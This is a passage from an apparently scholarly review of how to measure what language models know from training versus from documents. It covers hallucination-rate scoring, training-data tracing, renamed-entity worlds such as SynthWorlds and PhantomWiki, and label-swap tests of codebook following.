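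F1 here is the harmonic mean of the third and fourth columns. With c for the share of all questions answered correctly and t for the share attempted, it simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + t)

This rule penalises wrong answers only mildly. An extra guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 55.6% therefore gains by answering any question it has at least a 28% chance of getting right. Under plain accuracy, a guess can never lower the score.

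AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has a stricter rule. Its questions cover six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes a net score from −100 to 100 that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals unpunished. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, so a guess pays off only if it is more likely right than wrong. The firm also reports a *hallucination rate*:

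hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. When the benchmark appeared, the paper reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, which implies that GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all the questions.

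Accuracy has since risen a lot, but some of the best models still guess frequently. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The September and November rates aren't strictly comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others.

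The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks first. In standings from before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of only 11% and an accuracy that works out to about 59%. Some of the 9-point difference in accuracy could come from Fable 5.1 guessing more often, but the published figures don't show how much.

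### Right answers without the fact

A model can make an informed guess about a fact it hasn't stored. Always giving the most common answer for a type of fact earned points in Petroni and colleagues' test, and the wording of a question can narrow the possibilities further, for example when a person's name suggests a nationality. Multiple-choice questions make guessing easiest, because the model only has to recognise the answer.

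Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether models could answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the correct option. They replaced it with "none of the above", which became the right answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy dropped sharply across six models, but adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect. This suggests that many of the original correct answers depended on seeing the right option. Some models may also be biased against choosing "none of the above", so the drop probably overstates how little they know.

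Clues can also come from the structure of the subject. In a standard list of medical procedures, the code 57.95 stands for the replacement of a urinary catheter and belongs to a group of related codes from 57.0 to 57.99. A model that has stored what this group covers can rule out options about other organs without having stored the meaning of 57.95 itself. Its answer still relies on parametric knowledge, but of the group rather than the code the tester asked about.

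### Checking answers against the training data

Testers normally can't tell whether a fact was in a model's training data, because companies rarely publish that data. The nanochat models are an exception. These small language models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of about 97 million educational web pages. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) searched this collection for the answers to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia.

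Gu and colleagues used a search engine to retrieve the 100 pages that best matched each question. A program then looked for the exact text of the answer, and a language model checked whether the surrounding passage answered the question. This check matters because the right words often appear by accident. For a question about whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, the name Rihanna appeared only in a passage about Icelandic musicians. The researchers found an answer in the collection for 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items, and they call these questions *supported*.

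A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the following closed-book results, graded by exact wording (accuracy in percent):

| | Answer found in training data | Answer not found |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| SQuAD | 11.4 | 1.5 |

The right-hand column is an upper limit on how much guessing and inference helped, because it also includes facts that the search missed, for instance when a page put the answer in different words. So for this model and these open questions, hardly any of the closed-book score comes from guessing or inference. A larger model may be much better at inferring facts it has never read.

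The left-hand column shows that models often fail to recall answers that appeared in their training data. Repetition helps. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answer Gu and colleagues found on more than 50 pages as on those whose answer they found on 1 to 5. They saw no such trend in the smallest models, which have 561 million parameters and answered almost nothing correctly. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts exposure with less effort, by looking for sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace. This method can count sentences that mention both but don't state the fact.

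A model can fail a supported question for reasons other than a gap in memory. The best nanochat model, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered 28.3% of the supported Natural Questions items correctly closed-book, as graded by a language model. With a training passage containing the answer in the prompt, it answered only 52.8% correctly. It may have misunderstood the question or the passage in the remaining cases. The closed-book score therefore reflects these weaknesses as well as gaps in memory.

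Exposure in training is also associated with higher scores when the model has a document. Given SQuAD's own passages, the same model answered 77.9% of supported questions and 73.7% of the others correctly under lenient grading. The gap grew from 4 points to 11 when answers were graded by exact wording, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from phrasing answers as the key does. Gu and colleagues conclude that knowledge from training and knowledge from documents complement each other, but the two groups of questions differ in more than exposure.

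### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

A model's weights can contain a fact that the model doesn't give when asked. One of Jang and colleagues' models, for example, produced invented capitals in response to one wording but not another. Written reasoning sometimes helps a model find such facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pairs of models, each made up of an *instruct* model, trained to follow instructions, and a *reasoning* model, trained to work through a problem before answering. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the instruct model DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% when asked for the answer alone, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. When the prompt told both to work through the code hierarchy step by step, DeepSeek-V3 rose to 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 only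 to 79.2%. The gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5, even though the new prompt contained no medical facts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruct model already had most of the missing knowledge but could not access it. That is plausible, but going through the hierarchy may also help a model eliminate wrong options. They also tested models on PopQA, which has open questions about mostly obscure people and things, so there are no options to eliminate. Asking for an explanation along with the answer raised every instruct model's score there by 2.6 to 7.7 points.

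Reasoning step by step doesn't always improve recall. Wang and colleagues tested it on 16 models and found higher average scores on knowledge benchmarks for only 9 of them, with no statistically significant change overall. Many of these models are smaller than Zhang and colleagues' largest ones, and the benchmarks cover different material, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The reasoning and instruct models in these pairs differ in several stages of training, so comparing them can't show what produced the better recall. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained an instruct model, Qwen3-8B, on PopQA facts whose two halves never occurred together in a large text collection and which the model couldn't recall in three attempts. The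 test facts appeared often in that collection, but the model had failed to recall these too. The training and test facts had no types of relation in common, such as a person's occupation.

Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0% to 10.1%. Ordinary training on the correct answers to the same training questions raised it only to 0.96%. The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

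| Training method | Accuracy on test facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Supplied correct answers | 0.96 |
| The model's own correct answers, collected once | 2.40 |
| The model's own correct answers, collected anew for every batch | 9.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers collected once | 3.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers collected anew for every update | 10.1 |

Most of the gain thus came from the model repeatedly practising on its own fresh attempts. Since training contained none of the test facts, the model must have learned to use what it already stored better, or at least to guess better. It still couldn't recall around 90% of the test facts. They may be stored in a form that the training didn't help the model recall, or the model may never have learned them. The nanochat results show that a model hasn't necessarily learned a fact just because the fact appears often in a text collection.

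A closed-book score can therefore overstate or understate what a model knows. Lucky guesses and clues can raise the score, while refusals, unfamiliar wording and failed recall can lower it. These errors do not necessarily cancel out.

### One fact, several formats

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) challenges the assumption made so far that a model either has a fact or doesn't, and that a question is just a better or worse way of getting at it. The paper tests 230 simple facts, such as capitals and the instruments that musicians play, in six formats: completing a sentence, filling a gap, answering an open question, picking the right option, picking the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true.

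Their first experiment followed the language model OLMo-3-7B through 105 saved versions from its training. If all formats draw on one shared store, a fact that becomes available in one format should also be available in any other format that the model has already mastered. In symbols, for a fact f and a format t,

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other), E(t) )

E(f, t) is the first version of the model that reliably gives fact f in format t. E(f, other) is the first version that gives f in any other format. E(t) is the first version that has mastered format t, meaning that it reliably gives at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

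The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations that Elhelo and colleagues could test, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. They also found that the log-probability of a correct answer depends on an interaction between the fact and the format, beyond the sum of a separate term for each. This interaction, in the same sense as for definitions and documents, grew during training and explained 23% of the variance in the final 7-billion-parameter model.

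Some of these failures have a less radical explanation. Facts that a model first got right in an open question or a fill-in-the-blank item usually carried over to other formats better than facts it first got right in multiple choice. Picking from a list takes less knowledge than producing an answer, as Elhelo and colleagues point out, so a model can choose correctly using a vague association that is too weak to produce the answer. A model that gets only a quarter of the facts right in a format may also still be learning the format.

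In the second experiment, the researchers looked for where the weights stored each fact. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that met three conditions. Switching the set off had to spoil the answer. After the researchers replaced the subject of the question, such as "France", with meaningless symbols, restoring the set's activity had to bring the answer back. Both steps had to leave other facts in the same format, and the same fact in other formats, unchanged.

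The researchers found such sets in all four models they examined. In tests of OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, by at most 8%. They tested the sets on phrasings they hadn't used in the search, so these results don't depend on a few particular sentences.

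The experiment shows that some parts of a model are specific to one fact in one format, but it was designed to find such parts. The search rewarded sets of parameters that left everything else intact, so it would tend to miss parts that serve several formats. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute to the same fact. The results would look much the same if a model had a shared core for each fact and separate routes from it to each kind of answer. The facts were also well known, and the models had to be good at them in every format to be included.

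Reasoning step by step seems to give a model access to more than one of these routes. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the parts of the model used for a fact in the tested format cut direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy with written reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Switching off the most damaging parts belonging to another format cut direct accuracy by at most 8%, but accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%. Access to these extra routes may be why reasoning recovers facts that a direct answer misses.

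These findings mean that a tester can't measure parametric knowledge and task understanding separately, once each, and add the results. A claim that a model knows a fact is incomplete unless it specifies the question format. Comparisons between prompts remain valid if the format stays the same. But a multiple-choice test without documents and an open-question test with them differ both in the documents and in which facts the model can recall. A claim that a model lacks a fact, or that engineers have removed one, needs tests in several formats.

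### Reading the mix from internal activity

One way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to sort questions by which they seem to require. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions, is half knowledge questions and half reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus scored 58% on the knowledge half and Astra scored 50%. However, a model may recall the answer to a reasoning question from training.

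Wang and colleagues measured models' internal activity on 24 benchmarks to try to find out what the models actually do. One measure was *sparsity*, the share of numbers in a layer's output that are close to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity in the lowest layers varied between benchmarks, which might have reflected different demands on memory. When they added the same line, "Answer:", to the end of every prompt, most of the pattern disappeared, and the rank correlation between the old and new order of the benchmarks was only 0.37. The original differences had therefore mostly reflected how each prompt ended. Sparsity didn't differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with or without the added line.

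Wang and colleagues found a clearer contrast with a second method, a *linear probe*, which is a simple classifier trained to predict the correct option from the model's internal state before it answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe beat the strategy of always naming the most common option by 22 and 69 points on two knowledge benchmarks, and by 18 and 11 points on two reasoning benchmarks. In the other two models they tested, the probe did little better than that strategy on the reasoning questions. The difference between the two kinds of benchmark remained when they swapped the prompt templates.

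This fits the idea that a model can recall a fact while reading the question but has to write out intermediate steps to solve a logic problem. But the comparison covers only four benchmarks, and the smaller knowledge gain (22 points) is close to the larger reasoning gain (18 points). The wrong options on reasoning tests also tend to resemble the right one more closely, which could make them harder for the probe to tell apart. Wang and colleagues didn't switch off or alter any part of the models, so they describe their results as associations. Their measurements can suggest that a benchmark tests recall more than reasoning, but can't yet show whether a model recalled a particular answer or worked it out.

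## Renamed entities and invented worlds

A closed-book test gives little information about how much a model relies on stored knowledge when it also has documents. Replacing the name of every person, place and organisation in a text with an invented one can help measure this. The model's stored knowledge about the originals then no longer applies, but the question keeps its structure. Suppose Salaheddine Sidhoum becomes Tarvin Quell and Algeria becomes Velmora. The model can't recall facts about Quell's hunger strike, but it can still use its general knowledge of hunger strikes. The drop in score after renaming estimates how much of the original score depended on stored knowledge of these particular people and places. Changing one answer in one document would instead contradict the model's stored knowledge, and questions about recent events no longer exclude stored knowledge once newer models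 have been trained on data about those events.

In an early example of this approach, *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) replaced names in individual reading-test passages with other names from the same test, common names or arbitrary strings. Models did worse on all five datasets. Renaming a whole library that a system has to search is harder, because the changes must agree across pages. In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) give the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also require removing any hint from Beethoven's article that the two might have met in 1787.

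### Two worlds from the same facts

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, a separate project from NanoKnow, solved this by building two collections of encyclopedia pages that differ only in their names and dates. They started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triplets, such as Ryan Reynolds – place of birth – Vancouver. Beginning with the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, they followed these links outwards for 11 rounds and kept a densely connected core. A few relations, such as "located in", are far more common than the rest, so the sampling favoured rarer ones. The probability of following relation r from entity v was

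P(r | v) = n(r)^0.4 / Σ n(k)^0.4

where n(r) is the number of available facts about v with that relation, and the sum runs over all of v's relations. A relation with 100 facts is then about 6 times as likely as a relation with one fact, instead of 100 times.

A language model then invented the names under two rules. Each name had to fit the type of entity, so a city got a name that sounds like a city's, and links between names had to be preserved. For example, when the city of Vancouver became Metronis, George Vancouver, whom it is named after, became Altheon Metronis. The researchers added 39 years to every date, which kept the order of the dates and the intervals between them. They left out populations and physical measurements, because a mountain 8,848 metres tall is recognisable as Everest under any name.

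Another model wrote each page with the invented names first. It had no stored knowledge of these entities, so it couldn't add extra facts, whereas on a page about Austria it might have mentioned Vienna. It then put the real names back to produce the second version. Finally, the researchers told GPT-5-mini that each invented page described a real entity in disguise, and they deleted every page whose subject it guessed. Each world ended up with more than 6,000 pages and about 161,000 facts. Two people compared 798 facts with the pages meant to express them and found no contradictions.

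The two worlds share 1,200 *multi-hop* questions, which combine two to four facts from different pages. For example, to answer when the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for a Hugo Award for Best Short Story, the reader has to learn from one page that Harlan Ellison wrote it and from another that he was nominated in 1971. The worlds also share 1,000 navigation tasks, in which a model must get from one page to another within 30 steps by clicking links or going back.

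### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the *knowledge advantage gap* as

KA = P(real names) − P(invented names)

where P is performance on the same tasks in each world. They measure KA once when the model has only its memory (KA_base) and again when it has outside help such as retrieval (KA_ext). The difference KA_base − KA_ext is the amount by which the help closes the gap.

For the multi-hop questions, P is the F1 score for word overlap with the correct answer:

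| Setting | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Search between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Gold documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

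The closed-book row confirms that the invented-world questions contain almost no clues to their answers, so nearly all of the real-world score of about 20 points must come from knowledge of the named entities.

A single search before answering helps in both worlds but widens the gap between them, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. This change is an interaction, as with definitions and documents, but here the two factors are real names and retrieval. For GPT-5-mini, it is 49.8 − 21.6 − 24.4 + 0.2 = 4.0. If the four scores were independent, the margin of error on this change would be about ±4 points, so Gemini's 1.3 could easily be chance. The gap also widened for the other two models tested, but this is weaker support than it looks because all four models answered the same questions.

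When the model instead writes one reasoning step, searches again and continues, the gap is 5.2 points smaller than closed-book for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points smaller for Gemini. Both changes are larger than the margin of error, and both models improved in both worlds. A gap can also shrink because the real-world score drops. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, switching from one search to repeated searches cut the gap from 20.8 to 12.3 points because the real-world score fell by 10 points and the invented-world score by only 2. The model had trouble following the prompt's format.

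### Finding the page or reading it

In the last row of the table, the prompt contains every page needed for the answer, plus enough irrelevant pages to make ten. The advantage of real names disappears for GPT-5-mini and reverses for the other models, by up to 10.3 points. The models can evidently read and combine facts about unfamiliar entities, so most of the gap in the other rows must come from needed pages missing from the prompt.

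The retriever is part of the problem. With one search, the five highest-ranked pages included 56% of the needed pages in the real world and 45% in the invented one. The retriever, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to index the pages and choose among them, so stored knowledge affects retrieval as well as answering, even in a system that seems to separate memory from documents. For example, the question about the Hugo Award doesn't name Harlan Ellison, but a retriever whose language model already associates him with the screenplay may fetch the right page at once. In the invented world, the name would first have to come from another page. Searching between reasoning steps allows this, which may be why it helps more in the invented world. With that method, Gemini's retrieval rates were 61% in the real world and 58% in the invented one.

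Its F1 gap was still 8.5 points, though. When a page is missing, a model can fill in the fact about Ellison from memory but can't do so for his invented counterpart. Gu and colleagues call retrieval quality a main driver of the gap. Their figures support this but don't separate the effect of worse searching from that of the lack of remembered facts. Because the pages are paired, a tester could separate the two by giving the model the invented versions of the pages that the retriever found for the real question. Any remaining gap would come from the model rather than the retriever.

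The reversal with gold documents is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that stored knowledge of real entities interferes with models' use of the documents. Scoring could also contribute, since a model trained on text about the German Empire may answer "Germany" and lose points for wording, whereas an invented country has only the name given in the document. Some real-world questions may also be faulty. One published example is a question about when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", apparently an invented name that was not converted back to the real one.

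In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They took the introductions of 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten invented versions of every document. The models always received the document directly, without a retriever. All nine models did better with the real version, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. On reasoning questions whose answer changes with the names and numbers, the advantage was 6.5 to 8.1 points.

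Differences between the texts may explain the disagreement. In SynthWorlds, both versions of a page are new text, and any awkward wording from swapping names is in the real version. In MemoReason, models have probably met the real version in training, and it is the invented version that may be awkward. MemoReason's graders also accepted answers with the same meaning, so models weren't penalized for wording. Either way, the effect of real names is much smaller when the document is in the prompt than closed-book, where it is about 20 points.

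It is also unclear how real names help in MemoReason. Models seldom seem to ignore the invented document and recite the original fact, since only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers on reasoning questions matched the real answer. Unfamiliar names might have failed to trigger the memory, so Tighidet and colleagues repeated the test on four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The rate stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%. Memory may help with intermediate steps, or the models may just handle familiar text better.

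### Navigation without a retriever

The navigation tasks have no retriever to blame. The agent sees either only the links on each page or the links and the page's full text. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Links only, real | Links only, invented | Gap | With text, real | With text, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
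| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 17.8 |

Across all six models tested, page text narrowed the gap by 6 to 11 points, mainly by raising success in the invented world. The substantial gap that remained, despite equivalent links and text, probably comes from planning. In one real-world run, the agent reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although Belgium hadn't appeared on any page it had visited. Gu and colleagues found such outside references in 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini's when the agents saw only links. Page text cut these rates to 35% and 15%. Gemini's rate fell far more than GPT-5-mini's, yet its gap narrowed less (7.0 points against 9.3), so how often an agent mentions facts from memory is a poor measure of how much those facts help it.

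### Invented worlds with no real twin

PhantomWiki uses a program to create a population of fictional people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, so it has no version with real names. The program turns the facts into short pages using templates that produce sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." It then generates questions like "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" and uses logical rules to derive every correct answer. No language model writes any of the text, because one introduced factual errors in early trials.

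In a world of 50 people, with all the pages in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 50.7. Without a twin test about real people, it is unclear whether the chains of relationships are too long for the model or it lacks background knowledge that it would have had about real people. Gu and colleagues raise this objection to purely invented tests in general.

The objection is weaker here than it seems, because Gong and colleagues vary the difficulty of the questions. Models were nearly perfect on the easiest questions when all the pages were in the prompt, and their scores fell as the number of reasoning steps grew, so unfamiliar people are not the main obstacle. The design can also expose failures in searching. In a world of 5,000 people, GPT-4o scored 10.1 with one search but 36.9 as an agent that could keep looking up pages. PhantomWiki still can't show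 how much better a model would do on the same questions about people it knows.

Borrowing a real-world score from another benchmark doesn't solve that problem. Tighidet and colleagues point out that CofCA, an earlier comparison, used different questions for its real and invented documents, so the invented set may just have been harder. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests search agents on an invented miniature internet, leaves out questions that models could answer closed-book, but acknowledges that the remaining topics may still differ in familiarity.

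### Does renaming remove only memory?

The knowledge advantage gap is meaningful only if renaming leaves everything else about the task unchanged. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace the entities in existing multi-hop benchmarks, and discarded any question that a model could answer without documents in three attempts. On 74 HotpotQA questions, GPT-5's closed-book accuracy fell from 50.0% to 1.4%, as intended. But its accuracy with the gold documents also fell, from 83.8% to 43.2%, so the task may have changed in other ways too.

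The paper's main measure of quality, the gold score minus the closed-book score, doesn't show this loss. It rose from 33.8 to 41.8 points because the closed-book score fell even further. Some of the original 83.8% may have come from memory rather than from the documents. However, GPT-5-mini's F1 of 90 on the invented pages of SynthWorlds makes it unlikely that unfamiliar names alone lowered the score by 40 points, so the replacement probably damaged some questions. Careful checking takes a lot of time. For MemoReason, an AI agent drafted the questions and answers, people had to correct almost half of them, and the whole annotation took about 200 hours.

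Invented names could also be harder to process, for instance because a model splits them into more tokens. The gold-document results in SynthWorlds suggest that this matters little. The evidence in MemoReason is mixed. On questions whose answers stay the same, replacing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, replacing only the numbers and dates lowered the score by 4.5 points, which strange names can't explain. Its smaller loss from replacing names was within the margin of error. Using ordinary, well-known names would avoid odd strings, but a model may have learned facts about those people too.

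By design, renaming leaves general knowledge intact, such as the facts that hospitals have doctors and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. KA therefore captures only the parametric knowledge tied to named entities. For an exam on how drugs work, it would miss most of the model's knowledge of the subject. General knowledge also helps in the navigation tasks. Success with links alone was 13% to 20% in the invented world, partly because models could use the meaning of the links.

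Facts on a page can reveal who a renamed entity is. The renaming rule skipped the element einsteinium because it is written in lower case, so a page stating that it was named after a certain invented scientist would reveal Einstein. Gu and colleagues removed such pages. The intervals between dates can also identify someone, though less obviously. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born on 15 January 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born on 15 January 1974, and the intervals between Quor's awards match those between Silverberg's. The guessing test with GPT-5-mini guards against such recognition, and it is strict because the model in the real task isn't told that the names are disguised. A stronger model might still recognise pages that GPT-5-mini did not. The date shift also puts one of Quor's awards in 2043, though the page describes it in the past tense.

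Some invented names already exist. One SynthWorlds page replaces the name of an old encyclopedia with *The Midnight Library*, the title of a bestselling 2020 novel. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) builds names from the letter patterns of real ones and removes any that match existing entities, but cautions that this doesn't prove the names are absent from the training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) could check for names in the training data more directly, because the models it tests learned only from a public text collection. In a sample from each type of fact, the median invented name occurred in that collection at most twice, and the median real name between 112 and 1,989 times.

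An invented world stays unfamiliar only until a model trains on it. The SynthWorlds pages are public, so a future model could learn about Quor the same way it learned about Silverberg. Its closed-book score in the invented world might then rise above zero, so that test is worth repeating for every new model. Replacing the world is affordable, since the language model calls for SynthWorlds cost $372, about half of it for the guessing test. PhantomWiki generates a new world for each evaluation, although Gong and colleagues didn't test how well this protects against memorisation. A model trained on many such worlds could improve at the test by learning the fixed sentences and question patterns, without having seen any of the people in it.

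## Label names against label definitions

Renaming people and places stops a model from using its memory of them, but the model can still use parametric knowledge to interpret the label names. A model that has learned from thousands of articles about protests can use the label PROTEST sensibly while ignoring the definition in the prompt. On most reports, the everyday meaning and the project's definition lead to the same answer, so testers can't tell from accuracy which one the model relied on. They therefore keep the reports the same, change the codebook, and check whether the model's answers change as they should.

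### Six versions of one codebook

Take the report that Sidhoum staged a hunger strike, which He and colleagues label PROTEST. Each test gives the model a different prompt:

| Test | What the prompt contains | Answer that follows the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | The list of permitted labels | None to follow (the key says PROTEST) |
| Names and definitions | The usual codebook | PROTEST |
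| Placeholder labels | The usual definitions, under names such as LABEL_11 | LABEL_11 |
| Swapped labels | The usual definitions, with the one for protests now named MOBILIZE | MOBILIZE |
| Reordered entries | The usual codebook, last entry first | PROTEST |
| Exclusion rule | A note that PROTEST doesn't apply to texts about elephants, and a report with a line about elephants added | Anything except PROTEST |

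The difference between the first two scores shows how much the definitions add. If they add nothing, the model may not be using them, or it may already have learned what they contain. Placeholders help distinguish these explanations, because a model can't do well with them unless it uses the definitions. But they also require the model to keep track of an arbitrary code for every category, which may account for part of any drop in score.

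Reordering shouldn't change any answer, so testers count how many answers do change. They often summarise the result with *Fleiss' kappa*,

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the observed agreement between the answers under different orders and E is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means that every answer stayed the same.

The exclusion test runs the model on each report four times, with and without the note in the codebook and with and without the elephant in the text. The model should drop the label only when both are present. A model that ignores the note still gets three of the four runs right, so testers count a report as passed only if all four answers are correct. A report the model gets wrong in its original form fails automatically, so testers have to compare the result with ordinary accuracy.

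### Two answer keys for swapped labels

When labels are swapped, researchers can score the answer for each report against two keys. The *definition key* gives the name now attached to the matching definition, and the *name key* gives the label that was correct before the swap. Most studies report only one of these scores, which can hide whether the model followed the definitions or the label names.

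Suppose an invented test has three labels and moves all of them. The definition of a protest is now called THREATEN, the definition of a threat is called YIELD, and the definition of yielding is called PROTEST. For the report of Sidhoum's hunger strike, the definition key says THREATEN and the name key says PROTEST. YIELD matches neither. Two models label 100 such reports:

| | Matches definition key | Matches name key | Matches neither |
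|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Model B | 30 | 35 | 35 |

Both models score 30% on the definition key. Model A mostly uses the labels in their everyday sense instead of following the new definitions. Model B's answers are spread almost evenly, as random guesses would be, so the contradictory prompt may have disrupted its labeling. A tester who saw only the first column might conclude that both models rely on label names.

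With two labels, a valid answer that doesn't match one key must match the other. With three labels, the definitions can be assigned wrongly in five ways, three of which swap two labels and leave the third in place. In those cases, both keys give the same answer for reports that belong to the unmoved label, so those reports can't show which key the model follows.

A placeholder test on the same reports gives a baseline. If a model gets 60% right with placeholders and 30% right on the definition key after a swap, the misleading names probably lowered its score by about 30 points. Without the placeholder score, the tester couldn't rule out that the definitions were too hard for the model to apply under any name.

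### Seven tests on three codebooks

These tests of political codebooks come largely from Halterman and Keith's *Codebook LLMs*, a 2024 preprint published in *Political Analysis* in 2026. The paper uses three real codebooks, with 12 categories for political violence in Pakistan, 8 for protests in the United States and 142 for statements in party manifestos. Four of its seven tests are reordering, exclusion, placeholders and swapped labels. The other three are simpler and check whether a model returns only permitted labels, whether it can name the label for a definition copied word for word from the codebook, and whether it can do the same for the codebook's own examples.

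Three of the four models tested on the Pakistani codebook (7 to 12 billion parameters) did well on the simple checks, but all four were sensitive to the order of the entries. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, the two models that went on to the harder tests, did worse when the original label names were swapped or replaced with placeholders, and they did poorly on the elephant test. These models can evidently match a text to an identical definition in a long prompt, but they are much less reliable at applying that definition to a new text.

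Some errors on ordinary texts look like natural versions of the elephant test. Mistral-7B labelled a manifesto sentence supporting more education funding "WELFARE POSITIVE (or EDUCATION POSITIVE)", although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category. It also labelled an event in an American news report as a rally when the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event met the definition of a demonstration.

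The most striking result comes from removing parts of the Pakistani codebook. Besides the label name, each prompt could include six components: a definition, a clarification of what belongs in the category, another of what doesn't, a positive example, a negative example, and a closing reminder to answer with the label alone. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 was:

| Components in the prompt | Weighted F1 |
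|---|---|
| All six | 0.53 |
| Two of the six | 0.43 |
| Definition only | 0.20 |
| None, only the label name | 0.29 |

Adding a definition to the bare name made the model perform worse. *Codebook LLMs* suggests that the model isn't fully following the definitions, which would explain a lack of improvement more easily than a fall of 0.09. The missing reminder is another possible cause. The scoring program takes the first permitted label in the model's output as the answer, so it could record the wrong label if definitions prompt the model to discuss several categories before choosing one. The bare-name prompt also lacks the reminder, but it gives the model less to discuss.

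The comparison covers one model, one codebook and only 6 of the 64 possible combinations of components. Its result also doesn't hold for a larger model. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.113 from a full codebook on reports from the same Pakistani dataset. A definition on its own may still help that model less than the examples and clarifications that come with it.

The format of a codebook also affects scores. Rewriting the American codebook with separate headings for definitions, clarifications and examples raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.51 to 0.65. Additional training produced a larger gain on the Pakistani data, where about 21,000 labelled texts raised the same model's score from 0.53 to 0.82. The codebook was in the prompt during this training, but the model could also have learned the categories from the labelled texts, so the higher score doesn't show that it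 learned to follow definitions. A placeholder or swap test on the trained model could check whether it did.

### A result that depends on the missing key

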